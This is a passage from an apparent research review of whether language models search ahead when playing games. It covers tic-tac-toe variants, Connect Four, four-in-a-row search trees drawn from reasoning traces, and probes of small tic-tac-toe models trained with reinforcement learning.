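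A position in this language is a set of facts, such as which mark occupies which cell. Rules derive the legal moves and the facts that hold after a move. A rule for tic-tac-toe might state that a symbol has completed a column if it appears there in all three rows. Anything the rules do not derive counts as false, so even an untouched square needs a rule to carry its contents into the next position. A model can't assume that the rest of the board stays as it was.

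The researchers tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-OSS 120B and Llama 3.3 70B on four tasks. The table shows how often the whole answer was exactly right, averaged over the 35 games:

| Task | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-OSS 120B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give the position after one move | 96% | 84% | 81% | 31% |
| List every legal move | 84% | 69% | 71% | 14% |
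| Give the position after five listed moves from the start | 73% | 59% | 39% | 13% |
| Choose five legal moves from the start and give the resulting position | 65% | 47% | 35% | 10% |

These averages depend on the choice of games. Świechowski and colleagues chose the 35 games from a pool of 86, favouring those with large or fast-changing positions and those on which models had done especially well or badly in a pilot. The scoring is also strict. A list of legal moves with one missing counts as wrong, as does an otherwise correct position with misplaced brackets.

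The stronger models did well on small, regular games. Gemini 2.5 Pro made no mistakes in any of the first three tasks on Connect Four or on a large version of tic-tac-toe. In chess, it gave the right position after one move 85% of the time but produced a complete and correct list of legal moves only 15% of the time. So when models work from written rules, they find the simpler game much easier, as one would expect of a general procedure. In the earlier results, where models did well at chess and badly at tic-tac-toe, they were choosing moves.

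None of these tasks requires a good move, and the fourth explicitly allows random ones. The study therefore tests the step that a search has to repeat, but not the comparison of continuations, which is also essential to search. A model that fails at this step can't search reliably in its reasoning trace, but one that succeeds may still choose its moves by recall.

The results show how quickly mistakes add up. Gemini 2.5 Pro had to derive the opening position from the rules, then track the moves from there. It gave the exact position 86% of the time after one move and 73% after five. Its accuracy fell by about 4% with each further move, which matches its error rate when predicting the result of a single move from a given position. At that rate, it would follow a six-move line correctly about three times in four, and a search has to follow many lines. It made no mistakes in these tests on Connect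 Four, so such errors wouldn't be an obstacle there.

### Renaming every term in the rules

Świechowski and colleagues also replaced all the names in the rules, leaving only the language's own keywords. This produces an isomorphic game, because each new name stands for exactly one old one. They tried three kinds of replacement. The word "cell", for example, became "term12" when they used numbered placeholders, "openvessel" when they used unrelated dictionary words, and "AoinIj6" when they used random strings. The models then had to give the exact position after five moves:

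| Names in the rules | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-OSS 120B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 73% | 59% | 39% | 13% |
| Random strings | 64% | 41% | 8% | 6% |
| Numbered placeholders | 58% | 43% | 8% | 1% |
| Unrelated words | 52% | 31% | 1% | 0.1% |

Świechowski and colleagues describe the decline as mild and conclude that models can apply rules even without familiar words. This is fair for Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose drop with random strings was not statistically significant, but too generous to GPT-OSS 120B, which lost about four-fifths or more of its correct answers under every kind of renaming.

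Unrelated words lowered performance more than meaningless strings did, and the difference was significant for Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-OSS 120B. The researchers suggest that the words' everyday meanings interfere with the rules, whereas random strings have no meaning and are easy to tell apart. Numbered placeholders also have no meaning, but they look alike, so a model may confuse term12 with term13. These explanations are plausible, but the experiment does not test them separately.

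Renaming lowered scores more as the sequence got longer. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 9 percentage points lower with placeholders than with the original names after one move, and 18 points lower after ten. Being slightly less reliable at each step would have this effect, as in the earlier example of a six-move line, so the drop is weak evidence that the model had been relying on remembered games.

The Gemini models' mistakes in *farmers*, a trading game, give better evidence that expectations can override the rules. The written rules accidentally erase a player's stocks of other commodities when the player buys or grows one, because no rule carries them over. Gemini 2.5 Pro pointed out the omission when the researchers asked whether the rules had mistakes. Yet when predicting positions, the Gemini models kept the old stocks, as though the missing rules were there. A model that does this could play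 a disguised version of a familiar game well and still make mistakes when one important rule is different.

### The same games in eight languages

Translating a game changes its words but not its numbers, symbols or board. In *Skill Issue*, Cheng, Gaber and colleagues (2026) had small language models play against themselves, giving each side the rules and positions in a different language. If a model's skill did not depend on language, neither side would have an advantage once both had moved first equally often.

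The models were versions of Gemma 4, Qwen3 and Ministral 3 that are small by current standards, with about three to four billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). They played six games, including Nim and tic-tac-toe, in English, Arabic, German, Spanish, French, Hebrew, Malay and Chinese. Native speakers checked the translations. Each model played each game 400 times for every ordered pair of languages, for a total of 518,400 plays.

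For each language, Cheng and colleagues calculated a margin, wins minus losses as a share of all games, averaged over the other seven languages. The gap between a model's best and worst language was as follows:

| Model | Nim | Tic-tac-toe |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 0.02 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3 | 0.85 | 0.32 |
| Ministral 3 | 0.49 | 0.36 |

English was the strongest language on average for all three models, and Hebrew was consistently among the weakest. A model also tended to do better in languages where it scored higher on a general knowledge test, although eight languages is a small sample.

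The Nim results separate knowing the formula from using it. Here the players started with piles of 3, 4 and 5, and whoever took the last object won. The Nim-sum is 2, so the first player can win, but only by cutting the 3 to 1. That is one of 12 legal moves, and a random player would find it about 8% of the time. Gemma 4 found it more than 99% of the time in every language. The other two models did much worse, and their results varied greatly:

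| Language | Qwen3: right first move | Qwen3: mentions of the strategy | Ministral 3: right first move | Ministral 3: mentions of the strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 80.8% | 150,005 | 34.6% | 538,093 |
| Chinese | 74.3% | 85,605 | 20.8% | 537,476 |
| Spanish | 38.5% | 103,517 | 22.5% | 629,253 |
| French | 24.6% | 159,675 | 31.3% | 812,283 |
| German | 34.1% | 100,722 | 19.7% | 400,286 |
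| Malay | 26.7% | 70,660 | 15.6% | 236,289 |
| Arabic | 10.5% | 24,814 | 8.0% | 14,610 |
| Hebrew | 4.0% | 20,002 | 10.8% | 2,753 |

In Arabic and Hebrew, both models chose their first move about as well as a random player, or worse. They also mentioned the winning strategy much less often. When Ministral 3 did mention it in Arabic games, 70% of the mentions came from the 3.7% of game records in which the model had switched to Latin script. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the model has the knowledge but cannot reliably access it in every language. The mention counts may exaggerate the difference, because they would miss a description of the strategy that didn't name it, but this problem doesn't affect the first-move results.

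Qwen3 mentioned the strategy slightly more often in French than in English but found the right first move less than a third as often. It probably identified the right calculation in French but carried it out badly. Counting how often a model names a game or a strategy would not reveal this failure.

Tic-tac-toe has no comparable formula, and even Gemma 4's performance on it depended heavily on language. The model did worst in German, with a margin of −0.22, compared with +0.25 in English. When the researchers kept the game in German but had the model reason in English, its margin rose to +0.20, closing 89% of the gap. Reasoning in Spanish closed only 17%. Since the rules and positions were still in German, most of the difficulty must have come from the model's reasoning, not from reading the game.

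Cheng and colleagues also recorded which kind of line beat each model. Diagonals accounted for 37% of Gemma 4's losses in English, 45% in Arabic and 55% in Chinese. They see this as a sign that how well the model represents the board varies with language. A reliable search would find a threat on any line, so the shift is hard to explain if the model searches equally well in every language. But the share also depends on the opponent, because a model that checks every line equally well will still lose to more diagonals if its opponent builds more of them.

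These models are much smaller than those that Rada and Lisý tested, and Cheng and colleagues warn that larger ones may behave differently. But size alone does not determine how well a model plays, since Gemma 4 is about as small as the other two and its opening moves in Nim were almost perfect in all eight languages.

### Which changes of description hurt

A game's description can become unfamiliar without making the game harder to play. Two studies, one by Rada and Lisý and one by Świechowski and colleagues, tested GPT-OSS 120B. Its performance barely dropped when tic-tac-toe's X and O became B and W, but it almost stopped giving correct positions when every name in a set of logical rules changed. The first change affects two symbols on a small board, while the second affects dozens of terms that the model has to tell apart through five moves. The second test also requires an exact prediction,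 which a small error about the position makes wrong, whereas a player can still choose a good move despite such an error.

Models also do worse when a change alters what a player has to calculate or invites a misreading. The version of Nim with added stones does both, because it keeps the familiar piles but makes the size of the gaps matter. Some models that handled the light-bulb version well did worse on this one. Unrelated words in logical rules are misleading in a similar way, and they lowered performance more than random strings did.

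Translation had some of the largest effects, though it seems milder than any of these changes. One likely reason is the size of the models. Another is that Cheng and colleagues told the models to reason in the language of the game, whereas Rada and Lisý let their models restate a disguised game in any form. Many of those models probably turned numbers or stories back into a familiar board before choosing a move. Gemma 4 recovered when it reasoned in English, which shows how much this freedom can matter.

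In a further test of Number Scrabble, a researcher could tell a model to reason only about numbers and sums, without drawing a grid or mentioning tic-tac-toe, and check that its trace complied. If the model then played much worse, its earlier success probably depended on translating the game into tic-tac-toe. If it played just as well, it could evidently choose good moves without that translation, but the researcher would still have to check the trace to see whether it compared continuations.

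## Games that need more look-ahead: tic-tac-toe variants, Connect Four and four-in-a-row

Disguising a game changes how it looks but not how far ahead a player has to think. Researchers can also keep the rules and wording fixed and vary how much look-ahead a position needs. A player that searches only a few moves deep should do well when the decisive event comes within those moves and badly when it comes later. But a player that doesn't search at all can show the same decline, so researchers need to examine exactly where and how play gets worse.

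### Wins, blocks and forks in four games

*TTT-Bench* (Mishra, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on 412 questions. In each, the model is given the moves played so far and has to choose the next one. The positions come from ordinary tic-tac-toe and three variants that the researchers designed so that models could not have read about them.

| Game | Where players put their marks | What wins | Winning sets |
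|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | the nine points of a 3×3 grid | three in a line | 8 |
| Double | two 3×3 grids that share a column | three in a line on either grid | 15 |
| Cubes | the 12 corners of two cubes that share a face | four corners in one plane of either cube | 23 |
| Squares | the 25 points of a 5×5 grid | four points that form a small square, upright or tilted | 25 |

A program generated the positions and sorted them by what the right move achieves:

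- **Win:** the player to move can complete a winning set at once.
- **Block:** the player cannot win at once and has to stop the opponent from doing so.
- **Fork:** neither side can win at once, but the player can create two threats.

A player has to look one move ahead to see a win, two to see the need for a block and three to see that a fork works, counting both players' moves.

The researchers tested 26 open reasoning models with between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters and collected 16 answers per question from each. QwQ-32B, from Alibaba's Qwen team, did best at the ordinary game. It answered correctly this often:

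| Game | Win | Block | Fork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98% | 96% | 82% |
| Double | 96% | 96% | 51% |
| Cubes | 63% | 72% | 50% |
| Squares | 76% | 91% | 37% |

In the ordinary game, QwQ-32B's accuracy falls as the required depth grows, and 17 of the 26 models show the same pattern. The result is even clearer in the double game, where QwQ-32B almost always found wins and blocks, so it must have understood the board, but missed about half of the forks. Judging from the published scores, the ordinary game had only 22 fork questions and the double game 40. Asking each question 16 times doesn't make up for having so few positions.

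### Where the order breaks down

In the squares game, QwQ-32B found 91% of blocks but only 76% of wins. EXAONE-Deep-2.4B, a small model from LG, showed a similar gap in ordinary tic-tac-toe, finding 98% of blocks and 78% of wins. Limited search depth cannot explain this gap, because a search deep enough to find a block has already covered every immediate win. A model that checks the opponent's threats first and then stops would produce the gap. Mishra and colleagues also found that models often made a defensive move when they could have created a fork.

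Other models found forks as often as blocks. In the ordinary game, QwQ-32B-Preview, an earlier version of QwQ-32B, scored 85% on wins, 53% on blocks and 54% on forks. Guessing may have raised the fork scores, since a fork question can have several right answers while a block question has only one. This would also explain why some of the weakest models did best on forks.

In the cubes game, no model's scores follow the order from win to block to fork. Even QwQ-32B missed 37% of the immediate wins, which require no look-ahead beyond the move itself. The models probably had trouble identifying which sets of corners win. Under the rules, a player needs four stickers "on the same plane on either cube", and in the answers this includes planes that cut diagonally through a cube as well as its six faces. In one published example, the winning move completes a diagonal plane, so a model that checked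 only the faces would miss it however deeply it searched.

Mishra and colleagues also tested two stronger models, OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, with one answer per question. They scored 80% and 89% in the ordinary game but only 52% and 59% in the cubes game. The published results don't break these scores down into wins, blocks and forks.

### Winning moves that count as mistakes

The answers to the fork questions are incomplete, as a published example from the ordinary game shows. Alice holds A and H, Bob holds B and C, and Alice is to move:

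| | | |
|---|---|---|
| A (Alice) | B (Bob) | C (Bob) |
| D | E | F |
| G | H (Alice) | I |

The answer key lists G and I, each of which creates a fork. But D also wins. It threatens to complete a line at G, so Bob has to take G, which threatens to complete the diagonal at E. Alice takes E, which blocks him and threatens both F and I, and she wins on her next move. F wins too, because Alice can create a fork after any of Bob's four replies. Only E gives up the win. The key therefore marks two of the four winning moves as mistakes, though all four have the same minimax value.

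A model that searched five moves deep could choose D and lose credit for it. It is unclear how often this happened, but regrading the answers with minimax would show it. Some of the mistakes were real. In another published example, from the ordinary game, most models took the centre, which only draws, and missed the one winning move.

A model called LIMO did give the winning move in that example, but its reasoning was wrong. The reasoning had the opponent blocking and drawing, and it left out the second threat that made the move a fork. So a correct answer to a fork question doesn't show that the model identified the fork.

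### Other explanations for the decline

Even a perfectly steady decline in performance from wins to forks could occur without search. Newell and Simon's list of rules for tic-tac-toe also starts with winning, then blocking, then making a fork. A player who had learned the first two rules well and the third badly would show the same decline without looking ahead. A player can also find a fork by counting lines, as the program that wrote the answers did. It placed a mark on each free point and counted the winning sets that then needed only one more mark.

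Effort, measured by how much a model writes, would be more informative, because a model that searches should have more to do when the decisive event is further away. Mishra and colleagues found that models wrote more for these games than for the school mathematics problems in MATH 500, and about as much as for the far harder contest problems in AIME 2024. But they compared average lengths for whole games. Comparing wins with forks within the double game would show whether models wrote more when they had to look further ahead.

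### Connect Four against random play and MCTS

Connect Four requires much more look-ahead than any of these questions. Rada and Lisý had their three frontier models play it against a random player and against MCTS limited to 5,000 simulated games. Each model played ten games against each opponent and moved first in half of them.

| Model | Wins against random play | Own moves per game | Wins against MCTS | Own moves per game |
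|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 10 of 10 | 4.9 | 0 of 10 | 10.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10 of 10 | 5.4 | 0 of 10 | 13.9 |
| GLM-5.2 | 10 of 10 | 5.9 | 0 of 10 | 6.2 |

The same models had drawn between 91 and 100 games out of 100 against perfect play at ordinary tic-tac-toe. We would expect this contrast if the models searched deeply enough for tic-tac-toe but not for Connect Four. However, Connect Four also has a larger board to read and far more positions, so the greater depth it requires is only one of the differences.

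Ten games can rule out only a fairly high win rate. The 95% interval for each model's win rate against MCTS runs from 0 to 28%, and a model that wins a quarter of its games against MCTS would still go ten games without a win about 6% of the time. The results also can't show which of the three models plays best. The ten wins against random play are even weaker evidence. A player who just drops every disc in the centre column wins about 80% of games against a random opponent on a slightly taller board, and at that rate would win ten in a row about one time in nine.

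Rada and Lisý point out that perfect play lasts until move 41, or about 20 moves per player, whereas the models lost after about ten of their own. They conclude that the models already fail in the opening. Short games don't show this, because a player who reaches a good position and then misses one threat also loses quickly. Perfect play lasts so long only because the losing side resists as long as possible.

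Since Connect Four is solved, a researcher could find the move in each game that turned a won or drawn position into a lost one, and count how many moves the opponent needed to force the win. If limited look-ahead caused the losses, the models would rarely make mistakes that let the opponent win at once, but would often make mistakes that let the opponent win several moves later.

### Players built without any search

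*Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* provides a useful comparison for these results because its players do no search. Claude Sonnet 5, a language model from Anthropic, wrote every weight of several small game-playing networks from the rules, without training them. Each network reads a position and chooses a move in a single pass.

The basic building block is a unit that checks whether several conditions hold together. If each of k conditions has the value 1 when true and 0 when false, the unit computes

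ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + … + x_k − (k − 1))

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. To check for a win in the top row, for example, the conditions could be "my mark is on the left", "my mark is in the middle" and "the right square is empty". If all three hold, the unit gives 3 − 2 = 1, and otherwise it gives 0. The network then adds up points for each move. A win earns at least a hundred times as many points as a block, a block at least a hundred times as many as a fork, and so on, so that lesser advantages can never outweigh a greater one.

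Where these rules gave a bad move in tic-tac-toe, Claude stored the position and its correct move as an exception. It found the exceptions by solving the game beforehand, but the finished network does not search during play. The same method worked for a small version of Connect Four, with four columns, five rows and three in a row to win. The full game has too many positions to check this way, so the network for it has only a few tactical rules and a preference for the centre, with no rule for forks.

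| Game | Unfinished positions | Stored exceptions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 4,520 | 80 | never loses |
| Small Connect Four | 104,399 | 751 | best possible result from every position |
| Full Connect Four | trillions | none | beats random play in 99.5% to 99.8% of games, loses all 800 against a four-move search |

The search counts both players' moves, so it looks only two moves ahead for each side. It uses minimax but skips branches that cannot affect the result.

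The full Connect Four network has almost the same record as the three frontier models, with near-perfect results against random play and no wins against a player that searches. The frontier models' results therefore don't show that they search in Connect Four. The results also don't show that the models fail to search, because a player with a shallow search could lose every game to a stronger player.

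Two models from other companies built Connect Four networks to the same specification, and these also lost every game to a player that searched. But a network built by Claude Opus 5, another Anthropic model, won about 27% of its games against a four-move search without searching itself. The search programs in these tests evaluated positions differently, so the results depend on how well the opponent evaluated positions as well as how far it looked ahead. In a better-controlled comparison, a player that combined the network's own evaluation with a two-move search beat the network in every game, which shows that search can add a great deal even when a player's knowledge stays the same.

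Chess endgame networks show how a player that doesn't search can look as if it searches only a short way ahead. With a king and rook against a lone king, one network found checkmate in 85% of the positions where mate in one was available, but it forced checkmate in only 0.57% of 3,000 full games against an opponent that always chose the most troublesome reply. The network also had rules for earlier moves, such as using the rook to confine the lone king, but its chosen move brought checkmate closer in only 7% of positions. A language model with similarly uneven rules would also do well on immediate wins and badly on longer plans.

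### Extracting search trees from reasoning traces

A more direct way to study search is to examine what models write before they move. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, May 2026) does this for four-in-a-row, which is played on a board with four rows and nine columns. Players take turns marking any empty square, unlike in Connect Four, where pieces fall to the bottom of a column. The first to get four in a row wins. The researchers chose the game partly because it probably appears less in models' training data than chess or Go.

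The tournament consisted of 1,404 games, with each of 27 models playing each of the others four times. Full reasoning traces were available for only 14 of the models. For the others, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, the companies provide only summaries, which leave out intermediate steps. The analysis therefore covers 9,696 traces from the 14 models.

GPT-5 turned each trace into a search tree. If a model wrote "I could play P, then they block at R, or I could play Q", the tree would have two branches, P and Q, with the opponent's reply R under P. GPT-5 was instructed to include only moves that the model explicitly considered in the trace.

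The researchers checked the method on 140 traces that a person had also converted into trees. The two trees had the same maximum depth in 98.6% of traces and were identical in 75%. Most of the differences were small, so GPT-5 seems to have recorded the moves in the traces fairly accurately.

### How depth and breadth relate to winning

Models that wrote larger search trees won more games. GPT-OSS 120B also wrote larger trees and won more often at the higher of the two effort settings tested. Differences in training can't explain that gap because the model was the same, but the extra text may also have helped it read the board.

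The deepest line in a trace averaged between 1 and 3.5 moves, depending on the model. An earlier study estimated that people look four to six moves ahead in the same game, and further as they become more expert. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the two figures measure different things. The earlier researchers inferred people's search from the moves they played, while Chen and colleagues counted the moves that models wrote down. A person thinking aloud might also mention only part of what they considered.

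The researchers then compared depth with breadth, the number of different first moves a model considered. Models that considered more first moves won more often, and depth had no significant effect after controlling for breadth. But the analysis covered only 14 models, and depth and breadth tended to rise together, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect of depth.

These results don't show whether play gets worse in positions that need deeper search, because the researchers compared whole games between models and didn't sort positions by how far ahead a player had to look.

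### Why the researchers call the planning myopic

Chen and colleagues also asked which parts of a tree best predicted the move a model chose. They gave every position a score h, based on how close each side's pieces are to the centre and how many unblocked twos, threes and fours each side has. They then compared several ways of using those scores.

Suppose a trace contains two moves, P and Q, with the position after P scored 3 and the position after Q scored 2. It also contains one reply to P, which lowers the score to −1. A player who uses the whole tree should prefer Q, because the reply makes P worse. The researchers call a player myopic if they look only at the position right after each move, and such a player should prefer P.

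They also fitted a mixture of the two. When a position s has further moves below it in the tree, its value is

V(s) = (1 − γ) h(s) + γ × (best value among the next positions, for whoever is to move)

The deeper moves have no influence on the value when γ is 0 and determine it entirely when γ is 1. The researchers estimated γ for each model from its moves.

For all 13 models with enough data, the myopic approach predicted moves better than the full tree. When only one of the two predicted a move correctly, it was the myopic approach 1,236 times and the full tree 512 times. The estimates of γ were close to 0 for every model. The researchers took this as a sign that models write out deep lines without acting on them.

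The trees were still useful, because knowing which first moves a model had considered improved the predictions, especially for models that considered only a few. Those models seem to make much of the decision when they come up with moves to consider, before comparing them in writing.

The result depended partly on how the researchers scored positions. When they replaced the chosen patterns with simple counts of pieces in every possible line of four, the myopic approach still did better than the full tree for all 13 models. But γ rose to 0.21 and 0.23 for two models and to 0.44 for GPT-OSS 120B at medium effort, where deeper positions had nearly as much weight as immediate ones.

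The scores also contain more information about the future than the word "myopic" suggests. If a model's move leaves the opponent with an unblocked three, the opponent can win on the next turn, and the score already includes that threat. Two unblocked threes of the model's own usually make a fork. A model could find the fork by looking three moves ahead, and the myopic approach would still predict its choice. Models that gave more weight to the opponent's threats won more games, as one would expect if considering the opponent's next reply helps.

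Incomplete trees may also put the full-tree approach at a disadvantage. If a trace mentions only a weak reply to a move, minimax will overvalue that move because the tree omits the stronger replies. The language model might treat the reply as weak and ignore it. When Chen and colleagues simulated moves from each approach, their method could usually identify which approach had produced them. This check is useful, but it doesn't cover a model that combines deep lines of play with judgements not written in the trace, since such a model follows neither approach.

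### Removing parts of a trace

The researchers also tested the influence of deep lines by deleting them. They took traces from three models, removed selected paragraphs, and had each model choose again with almost no room for new reasoning. They always removed the paragraphs that announced the final decision, so that the model couldn't simply repeat it. The table shows how often the move changed in each of the three models:

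| What else they removed | Chosen move's paragraphs | Paragraphs about the main rejected move |
|---|---|---|
| Everything about that move | 32.0%, 38.8%, 60.2% | 1.2%, 0.0%, 0.4% |
| All except paragraphs that mention only first moves | 4.1%, 2.5%, 4.5% | 2.1%, 0.0%, 1.7% |
| As above, but keeping those that mention only replies | 3.7%, 2.1%, 2.4% | 1.7%, 0.0%, 1.7% |

When they removed only the final decision, the move changed in at most 2.1% of cases.

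Removing everything about the chosen move from the written reasoning often changed the models' choice, so the reasoning clearly affected it. Restoring the paragraphs that mentioned only first moves, without the deeper lines of play, was nearly enough to bring the original choice back. This fits the view that the models chose without using those deeper lines.

But the restored paragraphs could include conclusions drawn from the deeper lines. Suppose a model works out that P leads to a fork and then writes, "P looks very strong." Deleting the analysis leaves that conclusion in place, and the model can choose P again by reading it. The deeper lines may still have determined the choice when the model first wrote the trace. The experiment shows only that the model didn't need them for its final choice once the rest of the text existed.

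Some of the decision may also happen outside the written tree. Depending on the model, 40% to 68% of moves stayed the same even after the researchers removed everything written about them. The models could still have used the board description or settled on the move inside a forward pass. In those cases, a tree in the trace may record reasons for a move the model would have chosen anyway.

A better test of whether a deep line matters would be to cut the trace off just after it, before any conclusion, change the line to end in a win for the opponent, and let the model continue reasoning. If the model still chose the move as often as before, the line probably had little influence.

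Chen and colleagues suggest several reasons why a model might ignore its own deep lines. It may be unable to carry values back from later positions to the first move, or it may have learned to respond to obvious threats instead. It may also have learned that its predictions become unreliable further ahead, which would make ignoring them sensible. Tests by Świechowski and colleagues lend this last explanation some support, because across 35 games Gemini 2.5 Pro tracked positions less accurately with every further move. But it made no tracking errors in Connect Four, so unreliable predictions may not be much of a problem on a board as simple as four-in-a-row's.

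## Inside small language models trained to play tic-tac-toe

A written trace shows only part of how a model chooses a move, so researchers can see more by training a small model on a small game and examining its activations as it learns. In *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, Aishik Nagar and Cheston Tan did this with tic-tac-toe and three language models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. They concluded that training led the models to rely more on information already in the prompt, such as whose turn it was, and did not teach them to reason about the game. Their results are fairly strong evidence that these models did not search reliably, but much weaker evidence about what the models did instead.

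### Training on the whole game

Nagar and Tan used two models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and a version of Meta's Llama 3.2 with 1 billion. They trained them with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, a program gives each one a reward r, and the training compares that reward with the rest of the group:

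A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes an answer more likely if A is positive and less likely if A is negative. Suppose a model writes four traces about a position, and only one ends in the best move. If that answer gets a reward of 1 and the others get 0, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so A is about 1.7 for the correct answer and −0.6 for the others. The same A applies to the whole trace, so training also reinforces any false statements about the board in the trace that ends in the best move.

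Training rewarded the models for using the required format, for choosing a legal move and, in the main experiment, for choosing the best move. The most accurate models were trained first to make legal moves and then to choose the best ones. A minimax program supplied the correct answers for all 5,478 positions, of which 958 are finished games. It ranked quick wins above slow ones, so a move that wins more slowly would count as a mistake.

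The models answered with a number from 1 to 9 when playing X and from 10 to 18 when playing O, so giving a valid answer required identifying whose turn it was.

Nagar and Tan divided the positions into training and test sets in two ways. The random split put about 80% of positions in the training set, so nearly every test position had a rotated or reflected copy there. The symmetry split put all rotated and reflected copies of a position in the same set, so no test position had a copy in the training set.

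### Which models learned to play

The table shows each model's best results on choosing the best move. The models had to use the same answer format before and after training, so learning the format cannot explain the improvement.

| Model | Before training | After training | After training, new symbols for X and O | After training, board drawn in characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 8.0% | 75.6% | 70.1% | 50.3% |
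| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 0.4% | 42.1% | 37.7% | 37.3% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 8.0% | 27.3% | 26.2% | 22.6% |

New symbols change the game's appearance only slightly, and they had little effect on performance. The largest model gave a third fewer correct answers when the board was drawn in characters instead of described row by row in words. The paper's main text reports a larger fall for this model, from 73% to 44%, and does not explain the discrepancy. By either figure, the model had not learned to play equally well from every description of the board. As in earlier tests of larger models, though, it may have misread the drawn board rather than chosen a bad move.

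Much of the improvement came from learning to make legal moves. Before training, the models gave a legal move only 12% to 27% of the time. In positions with five or more legal moves, a player choosing legal moves at random would pick a best move 39% of the time. After training, the largest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, picked a best move in 64% of these positions, while the other two did worse than random legal play, at 33% and 32%. Only the largest model clearly learned to choose good moves, so the rest of the evidence matters mainly for that model.

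The model was almost as accurate on new positions as on training positions, so it had not simply memorised its training data. Under the random split, its accuracy was 78.7% on training positions and 77.1% on new ones. Under the symmetry split, where the new positions had not appeared in training in any orientation, the figures were 72.9% and 71.9%. The model may have learned a set of heuristics or an unreliable search.

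The trained model could also use this knowledge in complete games. It played 154 games without an illegal move, whereas the untrained version forfeited 121 of 160. The trained model drew all 16 games against one of the lighter commercial models and lost 84 against stronger ones.

### Rotated boards as disguised games

A rotated or reflected tic-tac-toe board is isomorphic to the original, so each orientation works as a disguised version of the others. The rules, symbols and wording stay the same, and the model doesn't have to add numbers or interpret a story. A player who searches to the end of the game should find the same moves, rotated or reflected with the board.

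Nagar and Tan tested how often the largest model's choices matched in this way under the symmetry split:

| Symmetry groups | Matching moves, all pairs | Matching moves, one best move per board |
|---|---|---|
| In training | 56.7% of 1,484 | 60.0% of 857 |
| Not in training | 57.7% of 653 | 62.7% of 359 |

The last column is more useful because a perfect player must choose matching moves on the two boards when only one move is best, but could choose different ones when several moves are equally good.

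The model falls far short of this, and whether it had trained on a group of equivalent positions made no measurable difference. But its choices on the two boards are related. In positions with a single best move, it found that move about 62% of the time. If its successes on the two boards were independent, it would get both right in about 38% of pairs (0.62 × 0.62), and matching mistakes would probably add only a few more. Its moves actually matched in 60% of pairs. This doesn't require knowledge of symmetry, because a model that can find an immediate win will often find it whichever way the board is turned.

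Language models are also inconsistent when researchers rotate or reflect the boards of larger games. In *TsuGO* (2026), models solving Go problems gave matching answers 60% of the time after a 180-degree rotation and 64% after a reflection, although the test used only ten problems per model. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) suggests that models judge chess positions inconsistently because they have learned to evaluate positions as people usually write them. That explanation fits the tic-tac-toe results less well, because those models were trained on boards in every orientation.

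A player can search and still evaluate equivalent positions inconsistently. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) tested Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that uses Monte Carlo tree search, on 200,000 positions without pawns, where rotating the board produces an equivalent position. On a scale from −1 to 1, Leela's evaluations of equivalent positions differed by more than 0.05 in 20% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. Leela usually can't search to the end of a game, so it relies on learned estimates of the positions it reaches, and these estimates can vary with the board's orientation.

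A complete search of tic-tac-toe needs no such estimates. It could still go wrong if the player misread the board or lost track of a line, and a model whose output is partly random might give different answers for the same board. Repeating identical boards would show how much of the inconsistency comes from chance. The results rule out a reliable complete search, but not an attempted one that often fails.

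### What probes found before and after training

Nagar and Tan trained probes to read several properties of the position from the model's activations. They took the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model wrote its trace. They scored the probes by AUC, which for a yes-or-no property is the chance that a probe rates a random example with the property above one without it. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. These are the results from a middle layer of the largest model:

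| Property | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Whose turn it is | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Early, middle or late in the game | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Whether legal play could reach the position | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Patterns along rows, columns and diagonals | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Strategic situation | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Whether two boards are rotations or reflections of each other | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The strategic labels include "guaranteed win", "must block" and "draw". A probe could predict these labels better than chance, but it did no better after training than before, even though training made the model far better at choosing moves. A more flexible probe scored 0.75 before training and 0.73 after. To test for symmetry, the researchers compared the similarity of equivalent boards with that of unrelated boards from the same stage of the game. The score of 0.70 may partly reflect shared patterns of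 marks rather than a representation of symmetry.

A search would have to determine whether a position is winning, so the flat strategic score is some evidence that the model does not search before it starts writing. But a heuristic player should also detect an immediate win or a necessary block. Since the model got better at choosing moves while this score stayed flat, it must compute at least some of the information it needs elsewhere, perhaps while writing its trace, or store it in a form that these probes cannot detect.

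The probe for illegal positions distinguished boards that legal play could reach from boards it could not, but the model played the same way on both. Nobody had trained the model to flag illegal boards, so this isn't a failure of reasoning. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) makes the general point that probes can read information a model never uses.

### Sparse autoencoders and the changing map of positions

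The researchers also wanted to know which properties were most prominent in the activations. To find out, they used sparse autoencoders, small networks that break activations into simpler parts. A single activation often contributes to many unrelated concepts, which makes it hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder learns a large set of directions, called features, and approximates each layer's activations x as a combination of a few of them:

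x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Here d₁ to dₙ are the features, f₁ to fₙ measure how strongly each one is present, and b is a constant. Training the autoencoder rewards accurate reconstruction while keeping most f values at or near zero. Researchers can then look for what activates each feature. In this study, some features responded to phrases in the board description, such as "Row 1" or "empty".

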